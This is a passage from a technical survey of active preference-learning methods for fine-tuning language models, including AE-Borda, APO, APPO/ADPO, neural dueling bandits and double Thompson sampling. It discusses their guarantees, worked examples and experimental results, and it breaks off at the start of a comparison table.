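2. While the band holds, the best answer scores no more than the highest upper bound, and the policy's answer scores no less than the highest lower bound from any round. The loss of Borda score is therefore at most the gap between the two bounds.
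3. AE-Borda always selects the prompt with the largest gap, so this gap limits the loss at every other prompt as well.
4. At the selected prompt, the gap is no larger than the width of the band around the selected answer, 2ms.
5. Labelling an answer narrows the band around it. Over T rounds, the squared spreads of the selected answers add up to at most a constant times Γ_T, so at least one of the spreads is as small as √(Γ_T/T), up to a constant. The multiplier m grows like √Γ_T, and the product gives the Γ_T/√T in the bound.

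The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the kernel. If the functions are linear in d features, Γ_T grows like d log T, and the bound is of order L₁ d log T/√T. With the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice that allows any smooth function, the bound is of order L₁(log T)^(d+1)/√T. This bound still goes to zero as T grows, but with 10,000 labels the factor multiplying L₁ is about 7.8 for d = 2 and about 400 million for d = 10. Language-model embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee for them with this kernel.

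### APO and the confidence ellipsoid

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, do without the Borda function and model reward differences directly. They assume that the reward is linear,

$$r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top\theta^*$$

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features and θ* is an unknown list of weights. The Bayesian linear head described earlier has this form, with the embedding as φ. For a comparison, only the feature difference v = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) matters, because the chance that y wins is σ(vᵀθ*).

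In each round, APO fits an estimate θ̂ to all the labels so far with the usual cross-entropy loss, allowing only weight vectors up to a fixed length S. It then computes a matrix that records how much past comparisons have revealed about each direction:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_s \dot\sigma(v_s^\top\hat\theta)\,v_s v_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the comparisons labelled so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps H invertible. The factor σ̇ is the slope of the sigmoid, which equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that the first answer wins. A near-tie therefore adds about 0.25 times its outer product to H, while a comparison that the model predicts with 99% confidence adds 0.0099 times its outer product.

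With high probability, the true weights lie in the confidence ellipsoid

$$\big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \gamma^2\big\}$$

whose size γ grows slowly with the number of labels. The ellipsoid is short in directions that many informative comparisons have covered and long in the others. As θ varies over it, the reward difference of a pair ranges from vᵀθ̂ − γw to vᵀθ̂ + γw, where

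$$w(x,y,y') = \lVert\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\rVert_{H^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top H^{-1} v}$$

The width of the pair, w, is large when the feature difference points along a long axis of the ellipsoid. For a feature difference of length 1, after n labels on near-tied pairs in the same direction, the width is 1/√(λ + n/4). With λ = 1, the width starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after 12 labels and 0.25 after 60. If the model had predicted those first 12 labels with 99% confidence, the width would still be about 0.95.

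APO computes the width of every pair of answers to every prompt and sends the widest one to the labeller:

$$(x_t,y_t,y'_t) = \arg\max_{x,\,y,\,y'} w(x,y,y')$$

The outcomes of past comparisons affect the widths only through the slopes in H. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* therefore classes APO with G-optimal experimental design, a classical method that minimises the largest prediction variance. The paper objects that choosing by width ignores where the interval lies. Once the labels run out, APO averages its estimates of θ from all rounds and picks the answer with the highest reward under that average.

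### The APO theorem

The guarantee requires the Bradley–Terry model, features with length at most 1, and true weights with length at most S. It involves a constant κ, which is the largest value of 1/σ̇ over all pairs and all permitted weights:

$$\kappa = \max_{x,\,y,\,y',\,\theta}\frac{1}{\dot\sigma\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta-\phi(x,y')^\top\theta\big)}$$

The smallest possible κ is 4. It is about 102 if reward differences can reach 4.6, and about 10,000 if they can reach 9.2. With high probability,

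$$\text{SubOpt}(\pi_T) \le \tilde O\!\left(d\sqrt{\kappa/T}\right)$$

where Õ(·) hides constants, logarithms and powers of S.

The argument resembles the one for AE-Borda. Take any prompt, and let v be the feature difference between its best answer and the answer that the final policy picks. The policy's pick scores at least as high as the best answer under the averaged estimate, so the policy can lose reward only because the estimates differ from θ*. In each round, the estimate's error on this pair is at most the pair's width times the distance between θ̂ and θ*, as measured by H. APO selected the widest pair in that round, so this pair was no wider than the selected one. The selected pairs cannot stay wide, because each label adds to H in the direction of its own feature difference. The elliptic potential lemma limits the total of the squared widths to roughly d log T, apart from factors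 involving κ. Averaging over T rounds gives the 1/√T factor.

Halving the bound takes four times as many labels, and no selection rule can improve on that rate in general. Das and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its expected gap is at least about 0.3d/√T. In their construction, each of the d weights is either 1/√T or −1/√T. The best answer depends on every sign, but the weights are so small that T labels leave a substantial chance of getting each sign wrong. APO therefore has the best possible dependence on d and T, apart from logarithmic factors. Das and colleagues conjecture that the factor √κ is also necessary, but this remains open because, with many labels, the rewards in their construction are close together and κ stays near 4.

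The guarantee has the best possible rate but is not useful at realistic sample sizes. The bound requires about d²κ/ε² labels to ensure a gap of at most ε. For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible κ and a gap of 1, that is about 67 million labels even without the hidden factors, roughly a thousand times the size of the dataset behind zephyr-7b-beta. A gap of 1 means that labellers would still prefer the best answer 73% of the time on the worst prompt. Embeddings may vary mainly in far fewer directions, in which case APO could do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not cover that.

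### APO's objections to AE-Borda

Das and colleagues object most directly to choosing the second answer at random. If it is plainly bad, the first answer nearly always wins, so the label adds little information. This can greatly increase the number of labels needed. For example, suppose a prompt has two good answers, with rewards 6 and 5, and 98 bad ones with reward 0. The Borda scores of the good answers are 0.990 and 0.981. If each score is estimated separately from comparisons with random opponents, it takes about 3,000 labels for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Comparing the two good answers directly takes about 15, because labellers prefer the better one 73% of the time.

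The random opponent also makes each label an unbiased measurement of the Borda score, so AE-Borda cannot simply drop it. APO can choose both answers because it assumes that rewards are linear and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to connect each label to the weights. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a uniformly random string of tokens is trivially worse than any real answer, so their version for language models draws the opponent from a model instead.

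A second objection is that AE-Borda assumes the reward and the Borda score belong to the same class of functions. If the reward is linear in the features, the Borda score is an average of sigmoids and generally is not linear. Take the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 5, and let the reward be the only feature. Going from 0 to 1 raises the Borda score by 0.16. If the score were linear, going from 1 to 5 would raise it four times as much, by 0.63, but it rises by only 0.41. Giving every combination of prompt and answer its own feature guarantees that both functions are linear. But then 10,000 prompts with 100 answers each need a million features, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of features. The learner also cannot generalise from one answer to another.

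This objection is strongest against the linear form of AE-Borda, which is also the form with the better bound. A more flexible kernel can accommodate both functions, but the bound then has the much worse dependence on dimension. APO's bound also scales better with κ. As Das and colleagues note, it grows only with √κ, while AE-Borda's grows in proportion to κ because L₁ can be that large.

Das and colleagues' remaining objection is that AE-Borda looks for the Borda winner, the answer with the highest Borda score. They prefer the Condorcet winner, which beats every rival at least half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward is both. Without that model, the two winners can differ. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. Then A is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.51, while B has a Borda score of 0.66.

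Das and colleagues extend their method to such preferences with APO-Gen, a variant that assumes only that every prompt has a Condorcet winner and that the true preferences belong to a known class of functions. It keeps every function in the class that fits the labels well enough, and measures the width of a pair by how far two of those functions can differ on the winning probability. Unlike APO, it also discards an answer once the same rival beats it under every remaining function. The gap again shrinks like 1/√T, multiplied by measures of the class's complexity. In the linear Bradley–Terry case, this bound is looser than APO's by a factor of √κ.

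### A problem on which random prompts fail

Prompts are usually drawn at random, so APO's method of selecting them needs justification. Das and colleagues justify it by constructing a problem on which random selection gives a policy with a large suboptimality gap. The construction needs only two dimensions and two answers per prompt, and a small version can be worked out by hand.

Suppose there are N = 101 prompts and a budget of T = 10 labels, and the first answer is better for every prompt. The feature difference between the two answers is v_c for each of the 100 common prompts and v_r for the one rare prompt. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees, so v_cᵀv_r = −1/2. The true weight vector θ* points midway between them and has length α = 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.2. The better answer therefore has a reward advantage of α cos 60° = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 on every prompt, and a labeller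 picks it with probability 100/101, or about 0.99.

Random selection draws ten prompts, and the probability that none of them is the rare prompt is (100/101)¹⁰ ≈ 0.905. In that case, the ten labels on common prompts are all correct with the same probability, so the probability of both events is (100/101)²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

In that case, the learner has seen the same result ten times, and the loss depends on the weights only through v_cᵀθ. The loss is smallest when this product is as large as the length limit allows, so the estimate θ̂ points in the direction of v_c. This estimate ranks the answers correctly on the common prompts. On the rare prompt, the predicted reward difference is v_rᵀθ̂, which is −1/2 times the length of θ̂, so the policy picks the worse answer and loses 4.6 in reward.

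Now compare what APO would do with the same ten labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, evaluate H at θ = 0, where every slope is 1/4, and set λ = 1. Then H = I + 2.5 v_c v_cᵀ. A common prompt has width

$$w_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+2.5}} \approx 0.53$$

For the rare prompt, a quarter of the squared length of v_r lies along v_c and three quarters lie at right angles to it, where no label has reduced the uncertainty. Its width is

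$$w_r = \sqrt{\frac{1/4}{3.5}+\frac{3}{4}} \approx 0.91$$

APO therefore selects the rare prompt next. If APO had chosen the prompts from the start, it would have selected the rare one by the second round at the latest, because all widths start at 1 and a single label on a common prompt lowers them to 0.89 for the common prompts and 0.97 for the rare one. After that it alternates, so ten labels give five on each direction. If all ten are correct, which has probability 0.905, the fitted weights point in the correct direction, midway between v_c and v_r, and the policy picks the better answer on every prompt.

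The example proves that drawing prompts at random can, with high probability, leave a large loss on some prompt, even if the features are right, the Bradley–Terry model holds and all the labels are correct. It doesn't show that this is common, because Das and colleagues built the problem to make random selection fail. If the angle between the feature differences were less than 90 degrees, labels on the common prompts would be enough, because an estimate pointing along v_c would also rank the rare prompt's answers correctly. The failure also depends on scoring the policy by its worst prompt, since the loss averaged over all 101 prompts is only about 0.05.

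The budget is also far smaller than the number of prompts. Random selection misses the rare prompt with probability 0.37 when there are 100 labels and about 0.00005 when there are 1,000. A real prompt collection may be much larger than the labelling budget, so the condition is realistic, but a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the collection will still appear in most random samples of a few hundred.

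The reward scale in the construction grows with the number of prompts, N. The better answer's advantage is ln(N − 1), which is 4.6 for 101 prompts and 9.2 for 10,001. Larger rewards make it likely that all the labels agree, but they also raise κ and so weaken APO's guarantee. With 101 prompts, and a limit on the length of the weight vector just large enough to admit θ*, κ is about 10,000. After ten labels d√(κ/T) is then about 63, although no policy can lose more than 4.6. The expression falls to 4.6 only after about 1,900 labels, and by then random selection would have drawn the rare prompt about 19 times on average.

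## Confidence-band rules applied to language models

AE-Borda and APO search over every possible answer, refit after every label, and use bounds that hold with a known probability. All three are impractical with a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Neural networks train on batches, so labelling and training on one comparison at a time would be very slow. The bounds require a reward that is linear in fixed features or smooth under a known kernel, but training a language model usually changes its features as well.

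Practical versions therefore choose among a few sampled or existing answers, label many pairs at once, and estimate the bounds. Each change can invalidate a step of the original proof, so a method's theorem may not apply to the version researchers test on language models.

### AE-Borda with DPO

Mehta and colleagues build on DPO to measure the uncertainty of the model that will answer users, not of a separate reward model. They use the reward that DPO implies, β log(π/π_SFT), where π_SFT is the reference copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

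To put bounds on this reward, they run the policy with several dropout masks. The upper and lower log-probabilities of an answer are then

$$\log \pi_{\pm}(y \mid x) = \sum_i \big(\mu_i \pm m\,s_i\big)$$

where μᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of token i's log-probability across the masks, and m = 4. Adding up the spreads makes the band grow in proportion to the length of the answer. If each of 100 tokens has a spread of 0.02, the two log-probabilities are 16 apart. If the token errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the band would be only 1.6 wide. The rule may therefore favour prompts with long answers even when the model is no less certain about their quality.

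Mehta and colleagues also considered ensembles and epistemic networks but chose dropout because it needs less memory. Dropout did worse than random selection in the control tasks of Shin and colleagues, so it matters whether its uncertainty estimates are good here. On 20,560 quiz questions, log-probabilities varied most for wrong answers, which Mehta and colleagues take as evidence that the estimates are "somewhat meaningful".

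The fine-tuned model writes the second answer, so an answer's Borda score becomes its chance of beating an ordinary answer from that model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward still has the highest score. The score also distinguishes good answers better, because they no longer beat almost every opponent. One round of this method, AE-Borda-DPO, has six steps:

1. Draw 96 prompts.
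2. For each prompt, sample candidate answers from the current policy and opponents from the fine-tuned model.
3. Convert the reward bounds into upper and lower bounds on each candidate's Borda score, averaging over the opponents.
4. Keep the 32 prompts with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound.
5. For each of these, pair the candidate that has the highest upper bound with a random opponent, and obtain a label.
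6. Take one DPO training step on the 32 labelled pairs.

The AE-Borda bound does not apply here. The dropout band is not guaranteed to contain the true score, and the search covers only the sampled answers. The final policy is also the trained network itself, whereas the theorem requires the policy that picks the answer with the highest lower bound. Each label is still an unbiased measurement of the candidate's Borda score, because the opponent is a random draw from a fixed model.

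AE-Borda-DPO has a problem with existing datasets of labelled pairs, which many experiments use. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers. If this training worked perfectly, the model's answer would always win, so every candidate would lose. Mehta and colleagues therefore designed an offline variant, AE-DPO, which uses the reward bounds directly instead of the Borda score. For each prompt, it calculates the gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound over the two available answers. It then labels the 32 prompts out of every 128 with the largest gaps. Mehta and colleagues accept that this gives up the Borda guarantee, but argue that it was weak for neural networks anyway.

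### Tests on four datasets

Mehta and colleagues first tested the original AE-Borda on ten random reward functions with one-dimensional prompts and answers. Each method started with 25 random comparisons and selected more until it had 500. AE-Borda had lower median regret and lower regret on the worst prompt than a version that chose prompts at random and one that chose both prompts and answers at random. This supports choosing prompts actively, at least in a setting close to the theory.

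The language-model tests covered eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless (HH) | Requests for help and requests for harmful content | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit posts and comments | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
| Haikus | 28,000 instructions to write a haiku with given details | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
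| Jeopardy! | 217,000 quiz questions | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |

GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels during training. For the evaluation, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, with each pair shown in both orders. On HH, SHP and Haikus, AE-Borda-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO with random selection, especially later in training. Mehta and colleagues could do only a few runs, so the standard errors are high and they call the results somewhat noisy.

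Their list of contributions includes a performance gain of "over 13%" compared with baseline methods under a limited label budget. This does not mean that the method needs 13% fewer labels. They do not say which model, dataset or label count the figure applies to. If it is a relative gain in win rate, it would raise a 60% win rate to about 68%.

The Jeopardy! test measured whether models learn to abstain when they do not know the answer. It ranked a correct answer above an empty one, and an empty one above a wrong one. Win rates hardly improved with either AE-Borda-DPO or random selection, which is unsurprising because learning one quiz answer rarely helps with another. AE-Borda-DPO abstained more often than random selection on questions it would have got wrong, but both methods abstained rarely.

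A separate experiment tested AE-DPO with Llama-7B on HH, SHP and Jeopardy!. On HH and SHP, it did better than both random selection and a rule that picks prompts whose answers have the most variable log-probabilities. Both active rules used dropout, so the difference suggests that focusing on uncertainty about the best answer helps, though these results were noisy too.

### Batch APO

Das and colleagues start from a fixed pool of prompts with two answers each, so Batch APO can choose which pairs to label but not which answers to pair. In each round it computes the width of the confidence band for every pair, sends the B pairs with the widest bands to the labeller, and updates the reward model by gradient descent. When the labelling budget runs out, PPO trains the language model against the final reward model.

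The widths use a simpler matrix than the H of the original algorithm:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s v_s v_s^\top$$

Unlike H, which gives less weight to comparisons with predictable outcomes, V counts all comparisons equally, so the algorithm does not have to recompute old terms whenever the reward model changes. Equal weighting also makes V independent of the labels, and the features come from a fixed model, so a developer could work out the whole sequence of selected pairs before anyone labels the first one. Batch APO spreads the labels over the directions of the feature space without adapting to the labellers' choices.

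Das and colleagues point out that replacing H with V does not affect their theorem, because the proof already bounds the widths under H by √κ times the widths under V. Their other changes do affect it. V stays fixed while the algorithm fills a batch, so it can select several near-duplicates that all look equally wide. Gradient descent may not reach the exact estimate in the theorem, and PPO's drift penalty can keep the policy from choosing the answer with the highest reward. The reasoning for shrinking the widest remaining pair still holds, but only for pairs in the pool, and the proved rate does not apply to the trained language model.

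In the first experiment by Das and colleagues, GPT-2 had to complete IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied preferences for a pool of 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO (5% of the pool) was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 pairs chosen at random (40%). A policy trained with APO's reward model from 10% of the pool then beat the policy based on the 40% random sample in 60% of comparisons. The reduction in labels is large, but the task is unusually simple. The labels concern a single quality, and there is no labeller disagreement because the classifier always prefers the answer it scores as more positive.

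The second experiment used gemma-2b and single-turn conversations from HH. A reward model built on Mistral-7B stood in for the true reward, and Das and colleagues used its scores to sort the pairs by difficulty:

| Reward difference | Pairs available | Pairs in the training pool |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | About 7,500 (43%) | 4,500 (56%) |
| Between 1 and 3 | About 6,500 (38%) | 2,500 (31%) |
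| Above 3 | About 3,300 (19%) | 1,000 (13%) |

They built this pool to show that careful selection matters, and expected random selection to do worse on it. APO's reward model was more accurate than random selection's for budgets of up to 4,000 labels. With 2,000 training labels each, APO's policy beat the random-selection policy 60% of the time, with the same Mistral model as judge. APO may have done better because it favours pairs with large feature differences, which are less likely to be near-ties. The advantage could be smaller on an ordinary sample, which contains fewer near-ties.

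### APPO and its label threshold

AE-Borda-DPO and batch APO rank the available prompts or pairs and label those at the top. The method of Ji and colleagues, called Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), instead takes prompts as they arrive and decides whether each one deserves a label. The pair consists of a random baseline answer and the answer with the highest optimistic advantage over it. The width of this pair, computed much as in batch APO, determines what happens next:

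- If the width is at most a threshold Γ, APPO uses the pair without a label and leaves the policy unchanged.
- If the width is above Γ, it draws a new first answer from its current policy and obtains a label. It then raises the probability of answers with a high optimistic advantage.

The theorem assumes linear rewards of at most 1 and a smallest gap Δ. Every answer is either among the best for its prompt or worse than the best by at least Δ. With Γ of order Δ/√d, where d is the number of features, the total regret and the number of labels after T prompts satisfy

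$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{Labels}(T) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

with high probability. Neither bound grows with T, so APPO eventually stops making mistakes and stops asking for labels. The proof has three main steps:

1. Every labelled pair has a width above Γ. The elliptic potential lemma limits the total of the squared widths to about d, up to logarithms, so there can be at most about d/Γ² labels, which is d²/Δ².
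2. When APPO skips a label, the threshold is small enough that its chosen answer must be within Δ of the best. By assumption no worse answer is that close, so the chosen answer is one of the best and adds no regret.
3. On the labelled rounds, regret grows like d times the square root of their number, which gives d²/Δ.

The second step depends entirely on the gap, Δ. Ji and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people cannot tell apart answers of almost equal quality, so these can count as equally good. In their example, the UltraFeedback dataset, the smallest gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.05 if rewards can be at most 1. For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, d²/Δ² is then about 6.7 billion labels, so the bound is no more usable at this scale than APO's. The theoretical algorithm also requires the value of Δ, which in practice means trying several thresholds.

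APPO's regret measures only the first answer. Ji and colleagues argue that only the selected answer matters, because users pick the better of the answers they see. But the baseline is a random answer, and the regret leaves out the burden on a customer who has to read it. APPO's regret bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, whereas the bound for an earlier algorithm, AURORA, grows with the square of that number. This is an important improvement for language models, although APPO still has to search all the answers for the best optimistic advantage.

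### What ADPO saves

The practical version, Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), works on a stream of existing pairs. It measures confidence by the absolute difference between the rewards the policy implies for the two responses. If the difference is at most a threshold γ, ADPO queries a label. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

In the main experiment γ was 1.3, so ADPO queried the label for a pair whenever it gave the more likely winner a probability below about 79%. At the start the policy was identical to the reference copy, so all implied rewards were equal and ADPO queried every pair. It made only 24 pseudo-labels in the first 50 training steps, but by step 950 it had made 43,904.

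ADPO measures confidence differently from APPO. APPO's confidence width falls as labels accumulate in a direction, even if labellers are evenly split. ADPO's reward difference stays near zero for a true near-tie, so ADPO would keep requesting labels for such pairs. ADPO retains the threshold, but Ji and colleagues say that their analysis of APPO does not apply directly to ADPO, so the regret and label bounds are not established for it.

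They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-Beta and Zephyr-Gemma, and included AE-DPO in the comparison. The benchmark average covers ARC and HellaSwag, which test common-sense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10. AlpacaEval measures a model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, here adjusted for answer length.

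| Model and method | Labels | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta, DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57 |
| Zephyr-Beta, AE-DPO | 28,000 | 63.28 | 6.64 | 11.89 |
| Zephyr-Beta, ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 | 3.68 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, AE-DPO | 4,219 | 66.04 | 5.96 | 3.54 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 | 3.81 |

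ADPO used 26% of the labels with Zephyr-Beta and 54% with Zephyr-Gemma. Its higher benchmark average with Zephyr-Beta comes mostly from TruthfulQA, where it scored 52.25 against 45.15 for DPO. On the two conversation tests, it did slightly worse than DPO with Zephyr-Beta and better with Zephyr-Gemma.

The choice of benchmarks favours ADPO. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-Beta with low-rank adapters and tested it on six benchmarks. ADPO used 32,000 labels and beat DPO on ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, but did worse on Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). Of these six, the 2025 version reports only the three on which ADPO beat DPO, along with the two conversation tests.

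It is also doubtful that the saving comes from choosing the right pairs. When Ji and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels in the 2025 experiment, ADPO needed 34,000 labels, 45% fewer than the full 62,000, and averaged 62.90, almost the same as DPO with all of them. But ordinary DPO was also improving little by then. In the 2024 version, DPO averaged 58.60 after about 35,700 labels and 58.66 after all 62,000, while ADPO without pseudo-labels averaged at most 58.50, with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Choosing pairs by reward difference was therefore no better than using them without selection.

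ADPO's advantage seems to depend on the pseudo-labels, even though many of them were wrong. About 76% agreed with the dataset, slightly below the 79% confidence that ADPO required, and about 10,400 training pairs had the opposite label. Separating the effect of the pseudo-labels from the effect of how ADPO chooses pairs to label would take a run that labels a random subset of pairs and uses pseudo-labels for the rest.

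### Neural contextual dueling bandits

APO and APPO both assume a linear reward. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace it with a neural network that takes a fixed list of features for each prompt and answer. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, chooses the prompt with the widest pair, as APO does, but selects the answers differently:

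- The first answer is the one with the highest predicted reward.
- The second is the one with the highest upper bound, where the width measures how uncertain its reward is relative to the first answer. In a Thompson sampling version, the algorithm draws a random score for each remaining answer from a normal distribution and picks the highest.

The first answer is therefore always a strong candidate, whereas APO would compare two bad answers if they formed the widest pair. To compute widths, Verma and colleagues use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at the weights' starting values, as a list of features. Near those values, a very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so they can adapt the confidence argument for linear rewards.

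For both versions, they prove that the suboptimality gap shrinks as √(d̃/T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d̃ measures how many directions the gradient features vary in. They say this rate is faster than those for AE-Borda and APO by a factor of about √d̃. This claim is surprising because Das and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than order d/√T in the linear case.

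The constants may explain the difference. The bound on the widths has the square root of an eigenvalue in its denominator, and this eigenvalue is positive only if the feature differences cover every direction. In d dimensions, with differences of length at most 1, the eigenvalue cannot exceed 1/d. Treating it as a constant therefore hides a factor of at least √d, which is enough to cancel the apparent improvement in the linear case.

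The theory covers nonlinear rewards, as the analysis of APO-Gen does but APO's main theorem does not. Verma and colleagues say that it also holds for preference models other than Bradley–Terry, as long as preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. It requires a finite set of answers and fixed features, and the algorithm retrains the network after every label. The closest match in practice is a small reward network on top of a frozen language model, if the network is wide enough and the labels arrive one at a time. The guarantee does not extend to fine-tuning the language model itself, and the experiments used only synthetic preference data. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which introduces a later method for selecting DPO training pairs, has a similar motivation and criticises earlier work in its abstract for weak theory or for assuming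 linear rewards.

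## Double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network

Confidence-band rules choose comparisons by calculating bounds on rewards. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, uses random draws instead. The learner draws one reward function from those that are plausible given the data, chooses the action that function ranks highest, and uses the result to revise how plausible each function is. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions and compares their top-ranked answers. In simulated tests with a language model, it matched the performance achieved with 30,000 randomly selected comparisons using about a tenth as many.

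### Why a comparison needs two draws

Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best. Suppose that, given the data, action A has a 70% chance of being best, B has a 30% chance, and C has none. A randomly drawn reward function then ranks A first 70% of the time and B first 30%, so the learner never picks C, even if it is very uncertain about how bad C is. As data accumulate, the drawn reward functions agree more often on the best action, so exploration decreases without a preset schedule.

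Exact Thompson sampling draws a reward function from the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the data. This is infeasible for a large neural network. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* instead draws an epistemic index z and acts on the function that z selects. With an ensemble of ten heads, the learner picks a head at random.

A comparison needs two different answers, but one draw gives only one best answer. A single draw can still supply both if the drawn model samples its responses at random. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, using a toy language with two tokens. For each prompt, a randomly chosen member of an ensemble of small language models generated both responses. The ensemble learned much faster than a single model, but the goal was to reproduce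 the spread of preferences in a population rather than to find the best answer.

Drawing two reward functions and comparing the top answer under each helps find the best answer. If one function ranks A first and the other ranks B first, the first gives A at least a 50% chance of beating B, and the second gives A at most 50%. Unless both predict an exact tie, the label is evidence for one function over the other. Comparing the top two answers under a single function doesn't guarantee this, because every other plausible function may put them in the same order.

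### The dueling-bandit algorithm

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) developed the method for a fixed set of actions without contexts. The algorithm estimates a separate winning probability for every pair of actions, without assuming that actions have rewards. It looks for the Copeland winner, the action that beats the most others. If one action beats all the others, it is the Copeland winner.

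The algorithm represents its uncertainty about each pair by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability. If A has beaten B three times and lost once, a draw from the distribution for this pair exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.81. After 30 wins and 10 losses, the draw falls below 0.5 only about 0.07% of the time. Each round has four steps:

1. Use upper confidence bounds to rule out actions that are unlikely to be the Copeland winner.
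2. Draw a winning probability for every pair, and select the remaining action that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw new probabilities for the other actions against the selected one, and pick the opponent with the highest chance of winning. The selected action counts as its own opponent with a probability of 0.5. An action that almost certainly beats the selected one is not eligible, since the result would reveal little.
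4. Compare the two actions and update their record.

If every new draw in step 3 is below 0.5, the algorithm compares the selected action with itself. It is designed to do this because Wu and Liu count regret in every round, so once the learner has found the winner, comparing it with any other action would add regret. Drawing twice independently lets the algorithm settle on the winner and also abandon a wrong choice when the new draws favour another action.

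Step 1 guards against repeatedly selecting a strong action that is not the Copeland winner. Suppose action 1 beats every other action 50.1% of the time, while action 2 loses narrowly to action 1 but always beats the rest. Action 1 is the Copeland winner, but many of its sampled win probabilities fall below 0.5, so action 2 usually beats more opponents in step 2. Without step 1, the algorithm could select action 2 for a long time. Once the two have been compared enough times, the upper bound on action 2's chance of beating action 1 falls below 0.5, and step 1 rules action 2 out.

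With K actions and T comparisons, the expected regret is at most of order K² log T, provided that no pair is exactly tied. If one action beats all the others, Wu and Liu improve this to order K log T + K² log log T. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log T, so mistakes become rare. No algorithm can improve on the log T rate.

In tests on five web-search rankers, averaged over 500 runs, the algorithm had lower regret than eight of nine earlier algorithms. The ninth did better only when no ranker beat all the others. The eliminations rarely occurred in practice, although the proof depends on them.

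### The version for language models

A separate probability for every pair is impractical for language models, because each prompt has thousands of possible pairs but gets only one label in a round. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore draw whole reward functions, which carry what the model learned on one prompt over to others. For each prompt x, their algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Sample N candidate answers from the language model.
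2. Draw an epistemic index z and select the answer with the highest reward r(x, y | z).
3. Draw another index z′ and select the answer with the highest reward r(x, y | z′).
4. If both draws select the same answer, repeat step 3. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second answer uniformly at random.

Using a reward function makes the majority vote unnecessary, because the answer with the highest reward beats every other answer in that draw. It also rules out the trap above, since no set of rewards could produce those winning probabilities. The second answer no longer depends on the first, except that the two must differ. Comparing an answer with itself has no benefit here because Dwaracherla and colleagues judge only the final model. Wu and Liu's regret bounds do not apply, since this version drops the confidence bounds and uses an ensemble instead of an exact posterior.

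The redrawing step has a large effect. Suppose seven of ten heads rank answer A first, two rank B first and one ranks C first. Two independent draws would give the same answer 54% of the time. With redrawing, the rule compares A with B in 64% of cases, A with C in 31% and B with C in 5%. It therefore uses most labels to test the leading answer against a plausible rival.

The rule also gives a lot of influence to a single head that differs from the rest. If nine heads rank A first and one ranks B first, about 96% of comparisons are between A and B. This is desirable if the difference reflects real uncertainty, but wasteful if it is a chance result of training. When all ten heads rank the same answer first, the rule compares that answer with a random one, which is often poor.

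Many answers to a prompt may be about equally good. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that Wu and Liu's algorithm breaks ties at random and so tends to explore all potential winners, with regret that grows with their number. The language-model version has a similar weakness when two answers have almost equal rewards, because small differences between the heads decide which one each head ranks first. It can keep comparing the two even though the labels are nearly random and the choice hardly matters. In later experiments on building training datasets, where the aim is not to find the best answer, double Thompson sampling sometimes did worse than random selection.

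### Infomax and Boltzmann exploration

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with three other rules:

| Rule | What it uses | How it picks two of the candidates |
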